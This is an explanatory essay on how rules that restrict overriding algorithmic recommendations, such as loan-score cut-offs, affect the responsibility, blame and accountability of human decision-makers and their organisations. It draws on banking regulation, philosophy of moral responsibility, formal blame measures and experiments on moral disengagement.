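# How limits on overriding algorithmic recommendations affect who is held responsible

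## What override limits are and what responsibility means here

Banks, hospitals and courts use algorithms to propose decisions about individuals. The algorithm's output, called a *recommendation*, may be a plain proposal (refuse this loan) or a score that a rule turns into one. A person, the *decision-maker*, receives the recommendation and formally decides. A decision that departs from it is an *override*. The body that adopts the algorithm, the *deploying organisation*, usually has rules about overrides. An *override limit* is any rule, screen design or sanction that prevents overrides or makes them harder or riskier for the decision-maker. These limits matter for responsibility because people who hold someone responsible for a decision ordinarily assume that person could have decided otherwise.

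Suppose a woman who runs a small catering firm asks her bank for a loan to buy a second van. Three years ago a large client went bankrupt owing her money, and she fell behind on her own payments for five months. Because of those late payments, the bank's scoring system puts her just below the cut-off score and recommends refusal. The loan officer's file also contains the client's bankruptcy notice, proof that she has since paid everything she owed, and her new two-year contract with a school. He can see from these documents that she is a sound applicant.

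Lenders already have terms for what he wants to do. The *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2024) is a handbook for examiners at the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), with text dating from 2007. It calls approving someone below the cut-off a low-side override and refusing someone above it a high-side override. It also classifies overrides by their grounds. An informational override is based on facts that the scoring process did not include, a policy override on a special management rule for some type of application, and an intuitional override on a person's judgement instead of the model's result. Approving the caterer would be a low-side, informational override, and whether the officer can do it depends on the bank.

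### From free override to no override

With a *free override*, the officer can approve the loan against the algorithm's recommendation and need do nothing further. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021), a survey of 41 policy documents, reports that Allegheny County in Pennsylvania describes its child-welfare screening tool in roughly this way, with supervisors keeping full discretion over which calls to investigate. A US bank would have trouble giving its officers this much freedom, because the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, expects manual reviews, too, to follow the bank's written guidelines and leave an audit trail (*Lending and Loan Portfolio Risk Management*).

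The mildest real limit is requiring a *written reason*. The officer can still approve the caterer, but he has to explain why the late payments should not count against her. Writing the explanation probably burdens him less than having his name on the bank's record of the override. The FDIC lists holding staff accountable for following policy among the benefits of tracking exceptions.

Under *supervisor approval* he can only propose the override. The OCC describes "laddered" lending authority, in which the required level of approval rises with risk factors such as the size of the loan, the borrower's history and exceptions to policy. To get the loan, the caterer now needs both him and a supervisor who has never met her to believe her account.

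A *cap* limits how many overrides are allowed in total. The FDIC defines the low-side override rate as the share of applicants below the cut-off who received credit. If 200 people fall below it in a year and the bank caps the rate at 10 per cent, it can approve 20 of them. The caterer would get her van if she were the eighth deserving case but not if she were the twenty-first, even with the same application. *Bounds for rating override rates* (2012) reports that most financial institutions monitor how often staff override their wholesale credit ratings and typically take corrective action when the rate passes a set bound. An unverified story on a bankers' forum, in the thread *pricing and uw exception management for fl purpose*, describes a bank that moved to automated underwriting. It allowed 15 per cent low-side and 10 per cent high-side overrides for six months, then cut these to 10 and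 5. A *target* is gentler than a cap. The officer can still make the twenty-first approval, but their manager will want to discuss it.

A *one-way limit* permits departures in only one direction, such as towards more caution. The bank might let officers refuse applicants the system would approve but forbid them to approve applicants it would refuse. An officer under this rule has real discretion over the first group but none over the second, which includes the caterer.

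*No override* can take two forms, and the difference matters a good deal for responsibility. In the first, the software decides without an officer. The OCC describes retail lenders whose software sorts applications into auto-approve, auto-decline, recommended approve and recommended decline. Staff generally review the recommended results, but an auto-decline is final, and most decisions on unsecured loans fall into the two automatic groups. In the second form, an officer still enters the decision but has only one option available. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested this kind of screen in an experiment where people oversaw an autonomous delivery drone. The screen showed six possible actions, and the software disabled none, two, four or five of them. A loan officer left with only "decline" would still press the button, and his name could still be on the letter to the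 caterer.

Requirements for a written reason or a supervisor's approval are *soft limits* because they allow overrides but make them harder. A ban on overrides is a *hard limit*. A cap is soft until the quota runs out and hard afterwards, while a one-way limit is hard only in the forbidden direction. The order of strictness is therefore only approximate. For example, a supervisor who approves every override restricts the officer less than a reason form that takes an hour to fill in.

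### Why organisations restrict departures

The accuracy argument for limiting overrides starts with the cut-off, which a bank's management sets by weighing the revenue from approving more people against the cost of the extra bad loans. Below the cut-off, the bank has already judged the average loan not worth making. The FDIC (2024) considers too many approvals below the cut-off equivalent to having no cut-off at all. They also leave the bank unable to tell whether its results came from the model or the officers' judgement.

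The evidence that officers improve on the score is weaker than one might expect, though none of it is recent. *Bounds for rating override rates* describes the findings on credit ratings as ambiguous and quotes 2012 research in which loan officers' widespread discretion may not have made their assessments of borrowers more accurate. Green reviewed research on people using algorithms in many fields and concluded that their judgements about when to depart from the advice are typically wrong. He also reports an exception, an evaluation of the Allegheny tool in which staff caught many of its errors.

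Averages like these do not settle the caterer's case, because her officer has a bankruptcy notice that was not in the model's data. In an intuitional override, the officer relies on much the same facts as the model, and the model's result may well be the better one. A bank that applies a single strict rule to both kinds of override will stop some bad hunches and discard some good information, and which effect is larger will vary from bank to bank.

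Another reason to limit overrides is consistency. Officials who deal with the public, Green observes, have to treat everyone by the same rules and also respond to each person's circumstances, and no objective formula fixes the balance. In 1997 the OCC listed the consistent application of credit criteria among the uses of scoring, along with better compliance with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the US law against discrimination in lending. Inconsistent overrides can lead to discrimination. Suppose a second applicant has the caterer's score and an equally good explanation, but meets a less patient officer and is refused a loan. One such pair is bad luck, but if the people who get the benefit of the doubt are mostly white, the bank has a discrimination problem that no single file would reveal. This argument for limits weakens when the algorithm is itself biased, as Green says many government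 algorithms are, because a strict limit then keeps officials from correcting the bias.

The OCC notes that many bank managers also prefer to send as many applications as possible through the automatic routes because it is cheaper. If an officer spends a morning on the caterer's papers, that time may cost the bank much of what it would earn from financing one van.

### Three questions about responsibility

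Suppose the officer follows the recommendation. The caterer cannot serve the school without the van, loses the contract and closes the business. Asking who is responsible combines at least three questions.

*Felt responsibility* is how responsible decision-makers, such as the officer, judge themselves to be for an outcome. *Attributed blame* is how much observers (the caterer, her former staff, a local reporter) fault the officer, the bank or the scoring system. *Accountability* is a duty to explain the decision to someone who can impose consequences, such as a manager, a regulator or a court.

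The answers can differ. The officer may feel responsible for a refusal that everyone else attributes to bank policy, or feel no responsibility for one that the caterer blames on him. His employer may have to answer for a decision that he barely remembers. Faas and colleagues measured felt responsibility by asking participants to rate statements on a seven-point scale, and such ratings don't show how a court would rule. Green is mainly concerned with accountability. He argues that rules requiring human oversight let vendors and agencies shift accountability for an algorithm's harms onto low-level staff, who in practice cannot catch its errors.

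In lending, a bad override is also much easier to trace to a person than a bad refusal, and a cautious officer will notice this even without a rule on overrides. If the officer approves the caterer and she defaults, the bank records a loss and knows who approved the loan. If he wrongly refuses her, there is no loan to show that she would have repaid it. People who build scoring models have to make assumptions about how refused applicants would have performed, a procedure the FDIC calls reject inferencing, because lending to them just to find out would cost too much.

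### Control and knowledge

All three questions depend on an older one about when a person is actually responsible. Faas and colleagues draw on a standard philosophical answer with two conditions. The *control condition*, which they call causal, holds if the person could affect the outcome. The *knowledge condition*, which they call epistemic, holds if the person understood the situation well enough to do so.

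The control condition, as defined here, requires more than causing the outcome. An officer whose system lets him only confirm a refusal causes that refusal by pressing the button, but he doesn't meet the condition because he could not have issued an approval. Under a soft limit he does meet it, since he can still override the recommendation, but the burden of overriding can reduce his control by degrees.

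A person can have full control over a decision and still lack the knowledge that responsibility requires. Radiologists learn to recognise when a scan is going wrong, for instance because the patient has not held their breath. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) points out that AI systems seldom come with such signs, so users have trouble telling a sound output from a faulty one. Users' skills may also fade. The paper cites interviews with financial professionals who reported that, as they relied more on AI, they knew less about their customers' data and about how to do the work unaided. The caterer's officer meets the knowledge condition because he has her papers and knows why she scored badly. If his screen showed only "decline", he might never realise that the bankruptcy notice answers the system's objection.

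The two conditions can also fail together. In the drone experiment, participants with only one available action saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than participants who had a choice, and they felt less knowledgeable.

People who feel less responsible may do so for different reasons. *Displacement of responsibility* means treating an authority or a system as the real author of one's own act, as when an officer says, "I didn't turn her down, the computer did." *Diffusion of responsibility* means feeling less responsible because many parties contributed. For example, the officer may regard his own share as small because the vendor built the model, a committee set the cut-off, and a supervisor declined to sign. Displacement requires only one other party that seems to be in charge, while diffusion requires several, none of which has to be in charge. A hard limit therefore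 encourages displacement, and a chain of approvals encourages diffusion. On the related matter of accountability, the OCC remarks that individual lending authority makes it clear while committees can diminish it.

A bank officer who could only accept the algorithm's recommendation is right to hold the bank responsible. That excuse is much weaker if the officer could have overridden the recommendation by filling in a form.

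### What a low override rate can hide

*Automation bias* is the habit of following a recommendation out of routine or undue trust, with less independent checking than the case needs. Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into two kinds, which Green summarises. A commission error is following wrong advice despite evidence against it, as when the officer refuses the caterer with the bankruptcy notice in front of him. An omission error is failing to act because the system raised no alert, as when he misses a forged payslip in the next file because no warning appeared.

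People can defer too much to an algorithm even when nothing limits their power to override it. Green cites research on London police who used live facial recognition and did not have to accept the computer's matches. They judged matches correct three times as often as they actually were.

When a bank reports that its officers hardly ever override the system's recommendations, there are several possible explanations. Having to give reasons on a form may deter them, or they may defer out of habit and would do so even without the form. The system may be right nearly every time. The lending policy may be so loose that almost nothing counts as a departure from it. Both the FDIC and the OCC tell examiners that an absence of exceptions can point to a vague policy. Officers may also be changing the model's inputs to get a different recommendation, which leaves no override to count.

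Whether an override rate is low depends on the denominator. If a bank has 1,000 applicants, 200 of them below the cut-off, and its officers approve 20 of those 200 and refuse nobody above the cut-off, its overall override rate is 2 per cent and its low-side rate is 10 per cent by the FDIC's definitions.

To find out what a limit does, someone has to vary it. A bank could compare the same officers' decisions on similar applicants before and after it introduces the form. Faas and colleagues ran an experiment in which they gave different groups of participants different numbers of working buttons.

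## How much responsibility remains when options are removed or made costly

If a caterer complains that her loan was refused, a loan officer whose screen offered only "decline" can defend himself by saying he had no choice. This defence relies on the *principle of alternative possibilities*, which holds that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) reports that the principle has had broad support through most of the history of philosophy, and sets out several arguments for it.

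One argument starts from the maxim that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. If the officer deserves blame for refusing the caterer, then he ought not to have refused her, and so he must have been able not to. His screen made that impossible, so he doesn't deserve the blame. Another argument is that it seems unreasonable for critics to blame him if they can't say what he should have done instead.

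Ordinary excuses also seem to support the principle. People are slower to blame a thief who has kleptomania, or one whom a bully forced to steal. But an opponent can reply that such people have lost more than their alternatives. The kleptomaniac also lacks self-control, which may be what excuses him. The officer is a cleaner test because he lacks only a second button, and is calm, competent and well informed.

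### Frankfurt's objection

In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued against the principle that a person is morally responsible for an act only if he could have done otherwise. In his best-known case, Black wants Jones to do a certain thing but prefers not to intervene unless he has to. He waits until Jones is about to decide. If Jones is going to decide against it, Black will use a threat, a potion or direct manipulation of Jones's brain to make him decide and act as Black wishes. Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants, so Black never intervenes. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems just as responsible as if Black had not been there. Frankfurt adds in a footnote that a machine programmed to do the same could take Black's place.

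A bank could build something close to that machine. Suppose the officer's screen shows both buttons, but the software turns every approval below the cut-off into a refusal without his knowledge. He takes a dislike to the caterer and presses "decline" without opening her file. She could never have got the loan from him, but it would be odd for him to use this as an excuse when he finds out. Frankfurt would excuse only a person who acted "only because he could not have done otherwise", and this officer acted out of dislike.

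Frankfurt also describes people under threat, and these cases fit soft limits better. Suppose three officers have each decided to refuse the caterer, and the bank then announces that it will discipline anyone who approves an applicant below the cut-off. The first never changes his mind, whatever the penalty, so the threat has no effect on him and he remains fully responsible. The second panics, forgets his own reasons and refuses her out of fear alone. Frankfurt would not hold him responsible for the refusal, though he may still be responsible for his earlier decision. The third would have given in to the threat if he had decided to approve her, but he refuses her for his original reasons. On Frankfurt's view, he is as responsible as if the bank had announced nothing.

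Frankfurt concedes that it is usually very difficult to know which motive a person acted on. This is a serious practical problem for a bank, because all three officers can cite the same announcement. The best evidence is probably how each officer treated similar applicants before the announcement.

One reply from Frankfurt's critics matters a good deal for override limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an older case from John Locke, in which a man wakes up in a locked room, finds himself in company he likes and happily stays. He could not have left, but he could have decided not to stay, and protested or tried the door. We can blame him for the decision without blaming him for still being there. Jones has no such alternative, because Black controls his decision as well as his action. Bank software controls only the outcome, so the officer who disliked the caterer is more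 like Locke's prisoner than like Jones. He could have decided to approve her, and he deserves blame for deciding not to. It is much less clear whether he also deserves blame for her not getting the loan.

Other critics say that Frankfurt's cases are too strange to apply to ordinary blame. The encyclopedia responds with the example of a driving-school car that has two sets of controls. The learner turns right, and the instructor doesn't intervene but would have forced the car right if the learner hadn't turned. A one-way limit on loan officers is at least as ordinary as this example.

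A hard limit is a good excuse for an officer who presses "decline" reluctantly, but a weaker one for an officer who would have pressed it anyway, at least when it comes to his own decision and how carefully he made it.

### Escalating, refusing and resigning

What the officer should have done may not be an option on his screen. He could phone a manager, tell the caterer how to appeal, refuse to press the button, or leave the job. A hard limit prevents him from approving her but usually leaves him these options.

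The maxim that "ought" implies "can" is less helpful to the officer here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody is obliged to end world hunger, because nobody can, but a person may be obliged to relieve it as far as they can. Similarly, an officer who can't approve the caterer may still have a duty to pass her bankruptcy notice to someone who can.

It is harder to argue that the officer should not have taken the job. Defenders of the principle of alternative possibilities often allow *tracing* responsibility back to an earlier choice. If Tom becomes violent when drunk and can't stop himself from punching someone, we still blame him because he chose to drink. By analogy, an officer who accepted a job that consists of confirming refusals chose to enter a position where he could not override them. The analogy is imperfect because drinking changed Tom himself, while the job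 changed only the officer's options. The officer may also not have known when he accepted the job that the limit on overrides would make him refuse sound applicants. And if he had turned the job down, someone else would have confirmed the refusals.

That last point also weakens the case for refusing to press it. The application would presumably go to a colleague, and the caterer would get the same letter a day later. For some acts, such as torturing someone for money, it is no defence that someone else would do it. Refusing a loan for a van is far less serious, and a duty to resign over one such case would be hard to defend. A duty to escalate is much more plausible, because escalating requires little of him and might work. If the officer sees sound applicants refused every week and his managers ignore him, the case for leaving gets stronger.

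### Putting a number on blame

Most limits leave a person somewhere between a free choice and no choice. According to the encyclopedia, threats range from mild to overwhelming, and any line marking where they remove a person's alternatives would be arbitrary. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, avoid drawing such a line by treating blame as a matter of degree, from 0 to 1.

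Their formula compares what a person did with one alternative at a time:

degree of blame = (rise in the probability of harm) × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

The first factor is the probability of harm given what the person did, minus its probability under the alternative. If the alternative would have been no safer, this factor is 0. The second factor is a discount for the alternative's extra cost, which can include time, mental effort, emotional strain and danger. An alternative that costs less than what the person did earns no discount. N is a number larger than the cost of any available action, and it reflects how much weight cost should get. The larger N is, the less a costly alternative excuses the person. The final value is the highest result across all the alternatives.

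Suppose that, given the caterer's file, refusing her has an 80 per cent chance of being wrongful. Overriding the recommendation lowers the chance of a wrongful refusal to 10 per cent (head office occasionally reverses an approval), so following it raises the probability by 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70. With N set at 10, the officer's blame for a wrongful refusal is 0.70 × 10/10 = 0.70 if overriding has no extra cost. If overriding requires a tedious written justification, with a cost of 4, his blame is 0.70 × 6/10 = 0.42. If it puts his job at risk, with a cost of 9, his blame is 0.70 × 1/10 = 0.07.

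Now suppose he can't override but can escalate at no cost, and escalation succeeds 30 per cent of the time. The chance of a wrongful refusal is 10 per cent if escalation succeeds and still 80 per cent if it fails, so the overall chance if he escalates is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 80 = 59 per cent. Refusing her without escalating raises the probability of harm from 0.59 to 0.80, so his blame is 0.21.

| What the officer could have done instead | Chance of wrongful refusal | Extra cost | Blame for simply refusing |
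|---|---|---|---|
| Override freely | 10% | 0 | 0.70 |
| Override with a long written reason | 10% | 4 | 0.42 |
| Override and risk his job | 10% | 9 | 0.07 |
| Escalate only | 59% | 0 | 0.21 |
| Nothing | none to compare | none | 0 |

The 0 in the last row is an inference, because Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume that people always have choices. If there is no alternative to compare with, refusing cannot have raised the probability of any outcome.

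Because the highest result counts, an officer who can either override at a cost of 9 or escalate for free has a blame of 0.21, not 0.07. In this example, raising the cost of overriding beyond 7 does not reduce his blame any further, because he could still have escalated for free. Employers who think a harsh override rule fully protects their staff from blame may be overlooking this.

The formula's results depend heavily on N, which its inventors acknowledge is a matter of judgement. Raising N from 10 to 100 increases the blame of the officer who risks his job by overriding from 0.07 to 0.64. The formula also gives the same discount for a cost whatever its source, so a bank can lower its officers' blame by threatening them more severely. That may be right for the officers, but it would be strange if the threat did not count against the bank.

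The officer's blame depends on whose probabilities go into the formula. If he had never opened the caterer's file, he might sincerely believe that refusing her was no more likely to be wrong than approving her. With his own probabilities, his blame would be 0. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a similar case, in which a doctor prescribes a drug without reading the warnings about heart patients, and a heart patient dies. They would use the probabilities that the doctor should have had. By that standard, the officer's blame would again be 0.70, because the bankruptcy notice was in the file.

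This choice also affects how the formula handles Frankfurt's objection. The officer whose "approve" button secretly does nothing has no way of knowing this, so the reasonable probabilities for him are still 80 and 10 per cent, and his blame is 0.70, much as Frankfurt would want. If the button is visibly greyed out, his blame is 0 whether he refuses her with regret or with pleasure. Frankfurt thinks a person's motives decide the matter, but the formula for blame leaves them out, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat them separately in a definition of intention.

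### Several people who each could have helped a little

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also consider fishermen who all overfish until the stock collapses. If each reasonably expected the others to overfish, each bears little blame, because his own restraint would hardly have helped. But if the fishermen are treated as a single agent, their degree of blame is close to 1, because together they could have saved the fish. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave open how to divide the group's blame among its members.

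Chains of approval at a bank can work the same way. Suppose an override needs three signatures, signing costs nothing, and each person thinks the other two each have a 30 per cent chance of signing. One person's signature makes a difference only if both of the others sign, and the probability of that is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If nobody signs, each person's blame is 0.09 × 0.70, or about 0.06. These add up to about 0.19, while the group's blame is 0.70. Each person's low figure is a correct calculation from what they expect of the others, although diffusion of responsibility is usually understood as a feeling. The bank can change those expectations, for instance by letting any one of the three approve alone.

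### Measuring what the person adds

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) measure how much of a system's output comes from the human instead of the automation, on average over many decisions. They call this causal responsibility and do not present it as a measure of blame.

The measure uses *entropy*, a standard quantity for uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. In a simple case, human responsibility is the uncertainty about the final decision that remains once the recommendation is known, divided by the total uncertainty about the final decision:

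responsibility = H(decision, given the recommendation) / H(decision)

Suppose, for example, a bank's system recommends approving half of all applicants and refusing the other half. The officer reverses 10 per cent of each kind of recommendation at random. Half of the final decisions are still approvals, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Someone who knows the recommendation can predict the decision with 90 per cent accuracy, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the officer's responsibility is 0.47. If he reverses 2 per cent of cases, it is 0.14, and if he reverses none, it is 0.

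Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a simplified weapon system that classifies objects as targets or non-targets and always leaves the final decision to a human operator. The results come from a mathematical model, not from observing real operators, and the model assumes that the operator combines the machine's classification with their own information in the best possible way. When the machine is more than twice as good as the human at telling targets from non-targets, the human's responsibility falls below 20 per cent. When it is more than three times as good, responsibility is close to 0. Responsibility falls because a sensible operator nearly always follows a much better machine. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply requiring a human in the loop can be misleading and futile.

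In one result, however, if the operator and the machine's designers weigh mistakes very differently, the operator relies less on the machine even when it is three times as good, and human responsibility rises to between 40 and 50 per cent. A loan officer who worries more than his bank does about refusing sound applicants would presumably override the algorithm more often for the same reason.

The two measures disagree most sharply about an officer who is free to override and never does. When he refuses the caterer, his degree of blame is 0.70, because he could easily have approved her and that would have made a large difference. His causal responsibility is 0, because anyone who knows the recommendations can predict all of his decisions. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare one decision with the decisions he could have made instead. Douer and Meyer look at the pattern of decisions he actually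 makes, so their measure doesn't count the overrides he could have made.

A causal responsibility of 0 is therefore as hard to interpret as a low override rate. A high score doesn't prove good judgement either, since an officer who tossed a coin for every applicant would score 1. An officer who always did the opposite of the recommendation would score 0, because his decisions would be perfectly predictable from it. The measure also requires a stable pattern over time, which a bank that has just changed its override rules won't have.

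The first measure is more useful for deciding whether to blame an officer for a particular refusal, while the second is better for checking whether a bank that advertises human review gets anything from it. Douer and Meyer worry about organisations that give a person a role without the authority to carry it out, which researchers call a *responsibility–authority double bind*. They warn that falsely claiming that the person is responsible can expose them to unjustified liability and self-blame.

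### Does anyone inherit the responsibility?

When a hard limit lowers the officer's blame from 0.70 to 0, the formula doesn't transfer the 0.70 to anyone else, because the total amount of blame isn't fixed. Whether the bank is to blame is a separate question that depends on what the bank could have done.

The bank could, for example, have let officers override the model when they had facts it lacked. But the bank's share of responsibility is harder to calculate because it set the rule for all applicants. Suppose that 200 people fall below the cut-off, that a ban on overrides leads to 16 wrongful refusals among them, and that an exception for new facts would have reduced these to 10. For a randomly chosen applicant from this group, the ban raises the chance of a wrongful refusal from 5 to 8 percent. Before any discount for cost, the bank's blame under the formula is only 0.03 per applicant,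 although six people were wrongly refused loans because of the ban. It therefore makes more sense to assess an organisation's responsibility by the total harm from its rule than by a single refusal. The bank could fairly reply that the exception would also have let some bad loans through, and it can support this with figures.

Some philosophers think that in certain cases nobody is responsible. Andreas Matthias started this debate in 2004 by arguing that systems that keep learning after their release behave in ways their makers and users can neither fully control nor predict. When such a system does harm, there may be no person who meets the control and knowledge conditions for responsibility, which leaves a *responsibility gap*. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) summarise his argument in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*.

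The standard reply is that people can be responsible for a harm without having predicted it. *In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference abstract, reports Köhler and colleagues' argument that the standards of negligence and recklessness cover the vast majority of supposed responsibility gaps. People can be negligent (failing to take reasonable care) or reckless (knowingly taking an unjustified risk) without knowing exactly what will go wrong. The abstract also reports the opposing view that learning systems are unpredictable in principle, so blaming anyone for what the systems do is unjust unless someone has suitably constrained them.

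The reply is convincing for most override limits. A bank that forbids overrides can know that some applicants will have good explanations its model can't take into account, even if it doesn't foresee the caterer's case. If it gives them no route to a person who can act on those explanations, it is at least careless. People also chose the limit, and they understood what they were forbidding. A real gap in responsibility would exist only if reasonable care could not have prevented the harm. One might call that an accident instead, since people also suffer harms that are nobody's fault when no computer is involved.

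Even then, someone may owe the caterer an explanation. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) defend what they call strict moral answerability. They discuss AI agents, which carry out long series of actions that nobody can review one by one. They argue that whoever sets an agent's rules in advance must answer for what it does, even if they were not at fault, because they had the earlier opportunity to take precautions. The same reasoning suits a bank that fixes in advance what its officers may do. The bank would have to explain why it refused the caterer, even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. Having to answer for an outcome is a lighter burden than being to blame for it, so under this proposal we can hold someone to account without claiming that they did wrong.

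### Blame that lands on the wrong person

Blaming someone who had little control is a larger practical danger than having nobody to blame. Madeleine Elish calls this the *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) describes Elish's version as a human being absorbing the blame for a failure and so protecting the technical system from it. An officer who signs refusals that he can't change is in this position.

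Soft limits can also create crumple zones, though less visibly. Rubel and colleagues cite Ben Wagner's work on systems that formally rely on human judgement but give people too little time or training to exercise it, or wear down their attention through routine. If an officer has four minutes per file and the override form takes an hour, the bank can still truthfully say that he was free to approve the caterer. Under the blame formula, his degree of blame should be low because overriding takes so long, but a reporter who learns only that he had an "override" button will probably judge him more harshly.

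Applicants can also be blamed. Lima and colleagues argue that when a system explains its decisions, people may wrongly conclude that those affected had control over the result. A letter that gives "late payments" as the reason for refusal suggests that the caterer could have avoided the refusal by paying on time. It leaves out the client's bankruptcy and the bank's decision to ignore such circumstances.

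In these cases the organisation may be doing what Rubel and colleagues call *agency laundering*, which means using a technology or another process to obscure one's own responsibility so that other people can't demand an explanation. In their simplest example, which involves no computer, the chair of a university department wants to abolish a subject and has the power to do it, but would like to avoid a quarrel. The chair appoints a committee of people who are certain to abolish the subject and then tells the angry colleagues that it was the committee's decision.

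Their definition has five conditions. The organisation is morally responsible for some area of decisions. It gives a system, a process or another person a causal role in those decisions, and it attributes qualities such as neutrality or reliability to that system, process or person. In doing so, it obscures its own part in what happens. As a result, it fails to account adequately for matters it should answer for.

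The last condition separates laundering from honest delegation. A chair who believes in democratic government of the department may appoint an ordinary committee and correctly expect it to abolish the subject. This chair has to explain only the decision to delegate, which nobody has hidden. Likewise, a bank doesn't launder its agency if it tells the caterer, "We don't allow our officers to depart from the score, and these are our reasons." But it does if it tells her that the computer turned her down and doesn't mention the people who decided that no one could overrule it.

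Rubel and colleagues accuse Houston's school district of laundering. The district used EVAAS, a statistical system that estimates teachers' effectiveness from their pupils' test scores, to decide which teachers to dismiss. It defended the system as a reliable measure of pupils' progress. But how much pupils progress is different from how much a particular teacher contributes to that progress, and the American Statistical Association pointed out in 2014 that most studies find teachers have only a marginal effect on such scores. The district therefore gave the teachers it dismissed as ineffective a faulty account of why they had lost their jobs.

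They reach the opposite conclusion about *Loomis*, a Wisconsin sentencing case in which the judge mentioned a risk score but also gave his own reasons for the sentence. They admit that he may have been confabulating, that is, giving his own reasons for a decision that really came from the score. The same doubt applies to any justification written after the decision-maker has seen a recommendation. A bank that makes its officers explain their agreement as well as their overrides will get more explanations, but it can't be sure that those explanations describe how the officers decided.

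Rubel and colleagues point out that an organisation can hide its part behind the human in the loop as well as behind a machine, and that talk of a responsibility gap can itself be a form of laundering. In one of their examples, a manufacturer sells a self-learning toy without properly testing whether it can knock over a small child. If a child is hurt and the manufacturer says that nobody could have predicted what the toy would learn, it draws attention away from its own decision to sell the toy without proper testing. Similarly, a bank that says its model is too complex for anyone to answer for refusing the caterer draws attention away from its own simple decision to forbid overrides.

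## What constrained decision-makers feel and do

A loan officer whose software only lets him decline a caterer's application has a good excuse for the refusal, but he may still feel responsible for it. An officer who could easily have prevented the refusal might feel no responsibility at all. That is worse for the caterer, because people who feel no responsibility for a harm have less reason to avoid causing it. Several recent experiments test how override limits affect people's sense of responsibility, and some also test how they affect behaviour.

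### Moral disengagement

The psychologist Albert Bandura developed the theory of *moral disengagement* to explain how ordinary people come to violate their own standards. According to the theory, people usually behave decently because they expect to feel guilty if they don't, but they can do harm without much distress if they view the act in a way that keeps them from feeling guilty.

*It's Not My Responsibility* (Westover, 2025) lists seven ways of doing this, including displacement and diffusion of responsibility. The officer could also tell himself that strict lending protects savers (moral justification), that a loan shark would treat the caterer far worse (advantageous comparison), or that she will easily find the money elsewhere (distortion of consequences). He could think of her as just an application number (dehumanisation), or decide that she should have chosen her clients more carefully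 (attribution of blame).

An override limit makes displacing responsibility especially easy because it gives the officer an authority to point to. In two online experiments on why people approve discriminatory recommendations from data analytics, advantageous comparison and dehumanisation contributed alongside displacement, and dehumanisation increased with the number of people affected.

The theory treats displacing responsibility as a kind of self-deception, but that doesn't fit every override limit. An officer who has no alternative to following the algorithm's recommendation is right to hold the bank responsible, so feeling less responsible can be accurate rather than an excuse.

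### Answering emails for a hotel

In *It's not my responsibility* (a separate work from Westover's, despite the title), Jolly, Dunlop and colleagues (2025) ran two work simulations, with 276 and 256 participants. Participants played customer service officers at a fictitious hotel and answered 12 emails from guests. For each email, they chose between replies supposedly suggested by an AI system called SmartAnswer. The hotel would judge them by the bookings and revenue they brought in.

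Eight of the emails were routine, such as a question about storing luggage before check-in. The other four gave participants a chance to cheat a guest. In one, a guest named Maria had used her loyalty points for a booking that should have cost $160, but the hotel had charged her $300. Participants could arrange a refund of the $140, or tell her that $300 was the price and that they could do nothing about the missing points. A separate group of 21 people had rated both replies beforehand. On average, they gave the refund the lowest possible score for unethicalness, 1 out of 4, and the refusal 2.95. They also thought the refusal would be much better for an employee's performance figures.

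The two conditions differed in an email from the hotel's manager. One version told staff they had a good deal of freedom to make their own decisions about replies, and the other told them they had little. Thirteen other people rated the versions for decision-making autonomy, giving them averages of 4.23 and 2.00 out of 5, respectively.

In the first simulation, participants with little autonomy cheated guests for the hotel's benefit more often than those with a lot of autonomy. Both groups chose their own replies, though, and every dilemma included a fair one. A participant who refused Maria her money could have sent the fair reply just as easily. The finding is more troubling than if the software had allowed only the dishonest reply, because it suggests that a manager can weaken people's scruples just by telling them they have little say.

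Another reading is possible because the low-autonomy email in the first simulation also told staff that following SmartAnswer was in their "best interests". Some participants may have taken this as a threat, or as a hint that the manager cared more about revenue than about guests. Jolly and colleagues removed the phrase for the second simulation. The manager now said that the system would help staff meet their targets more efficiently, and asked both groups to look out for suggestions unrelated to the guest's question.

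The second simulation also measured responsibility more closely, by asking participants to rate from 1 to 5 how far they themselves, several authority figures and the customer should be held responsible for any negative consequences of their work. Participants gave these ratings before seeing any dilemma and again at the end. Those with little autonomy felt less personally responsible and displaced responsibility onto an authority, which could be a person or the technology itself.

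To measure personal responsibility, the study's registered plan used the rating taken before the first dilemma, when participants had nothing to excuse yet. A rating taken only at the end might reflect nothing but excuses, because people who had just cheated Maria would have an obvious motive to blame the software. The measure of displacement is less secure, because Jolly and colleagues changed how they calculated it after registering the plan.

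It is harder to prove that feeling less responsible causes the cheating, because the experimenters could randomly assign the manager's emails but not the participants' feelings. A restricted participant might have felt less responsible and separately concluded that the hotel wanted the money, which could also explain the cheating.

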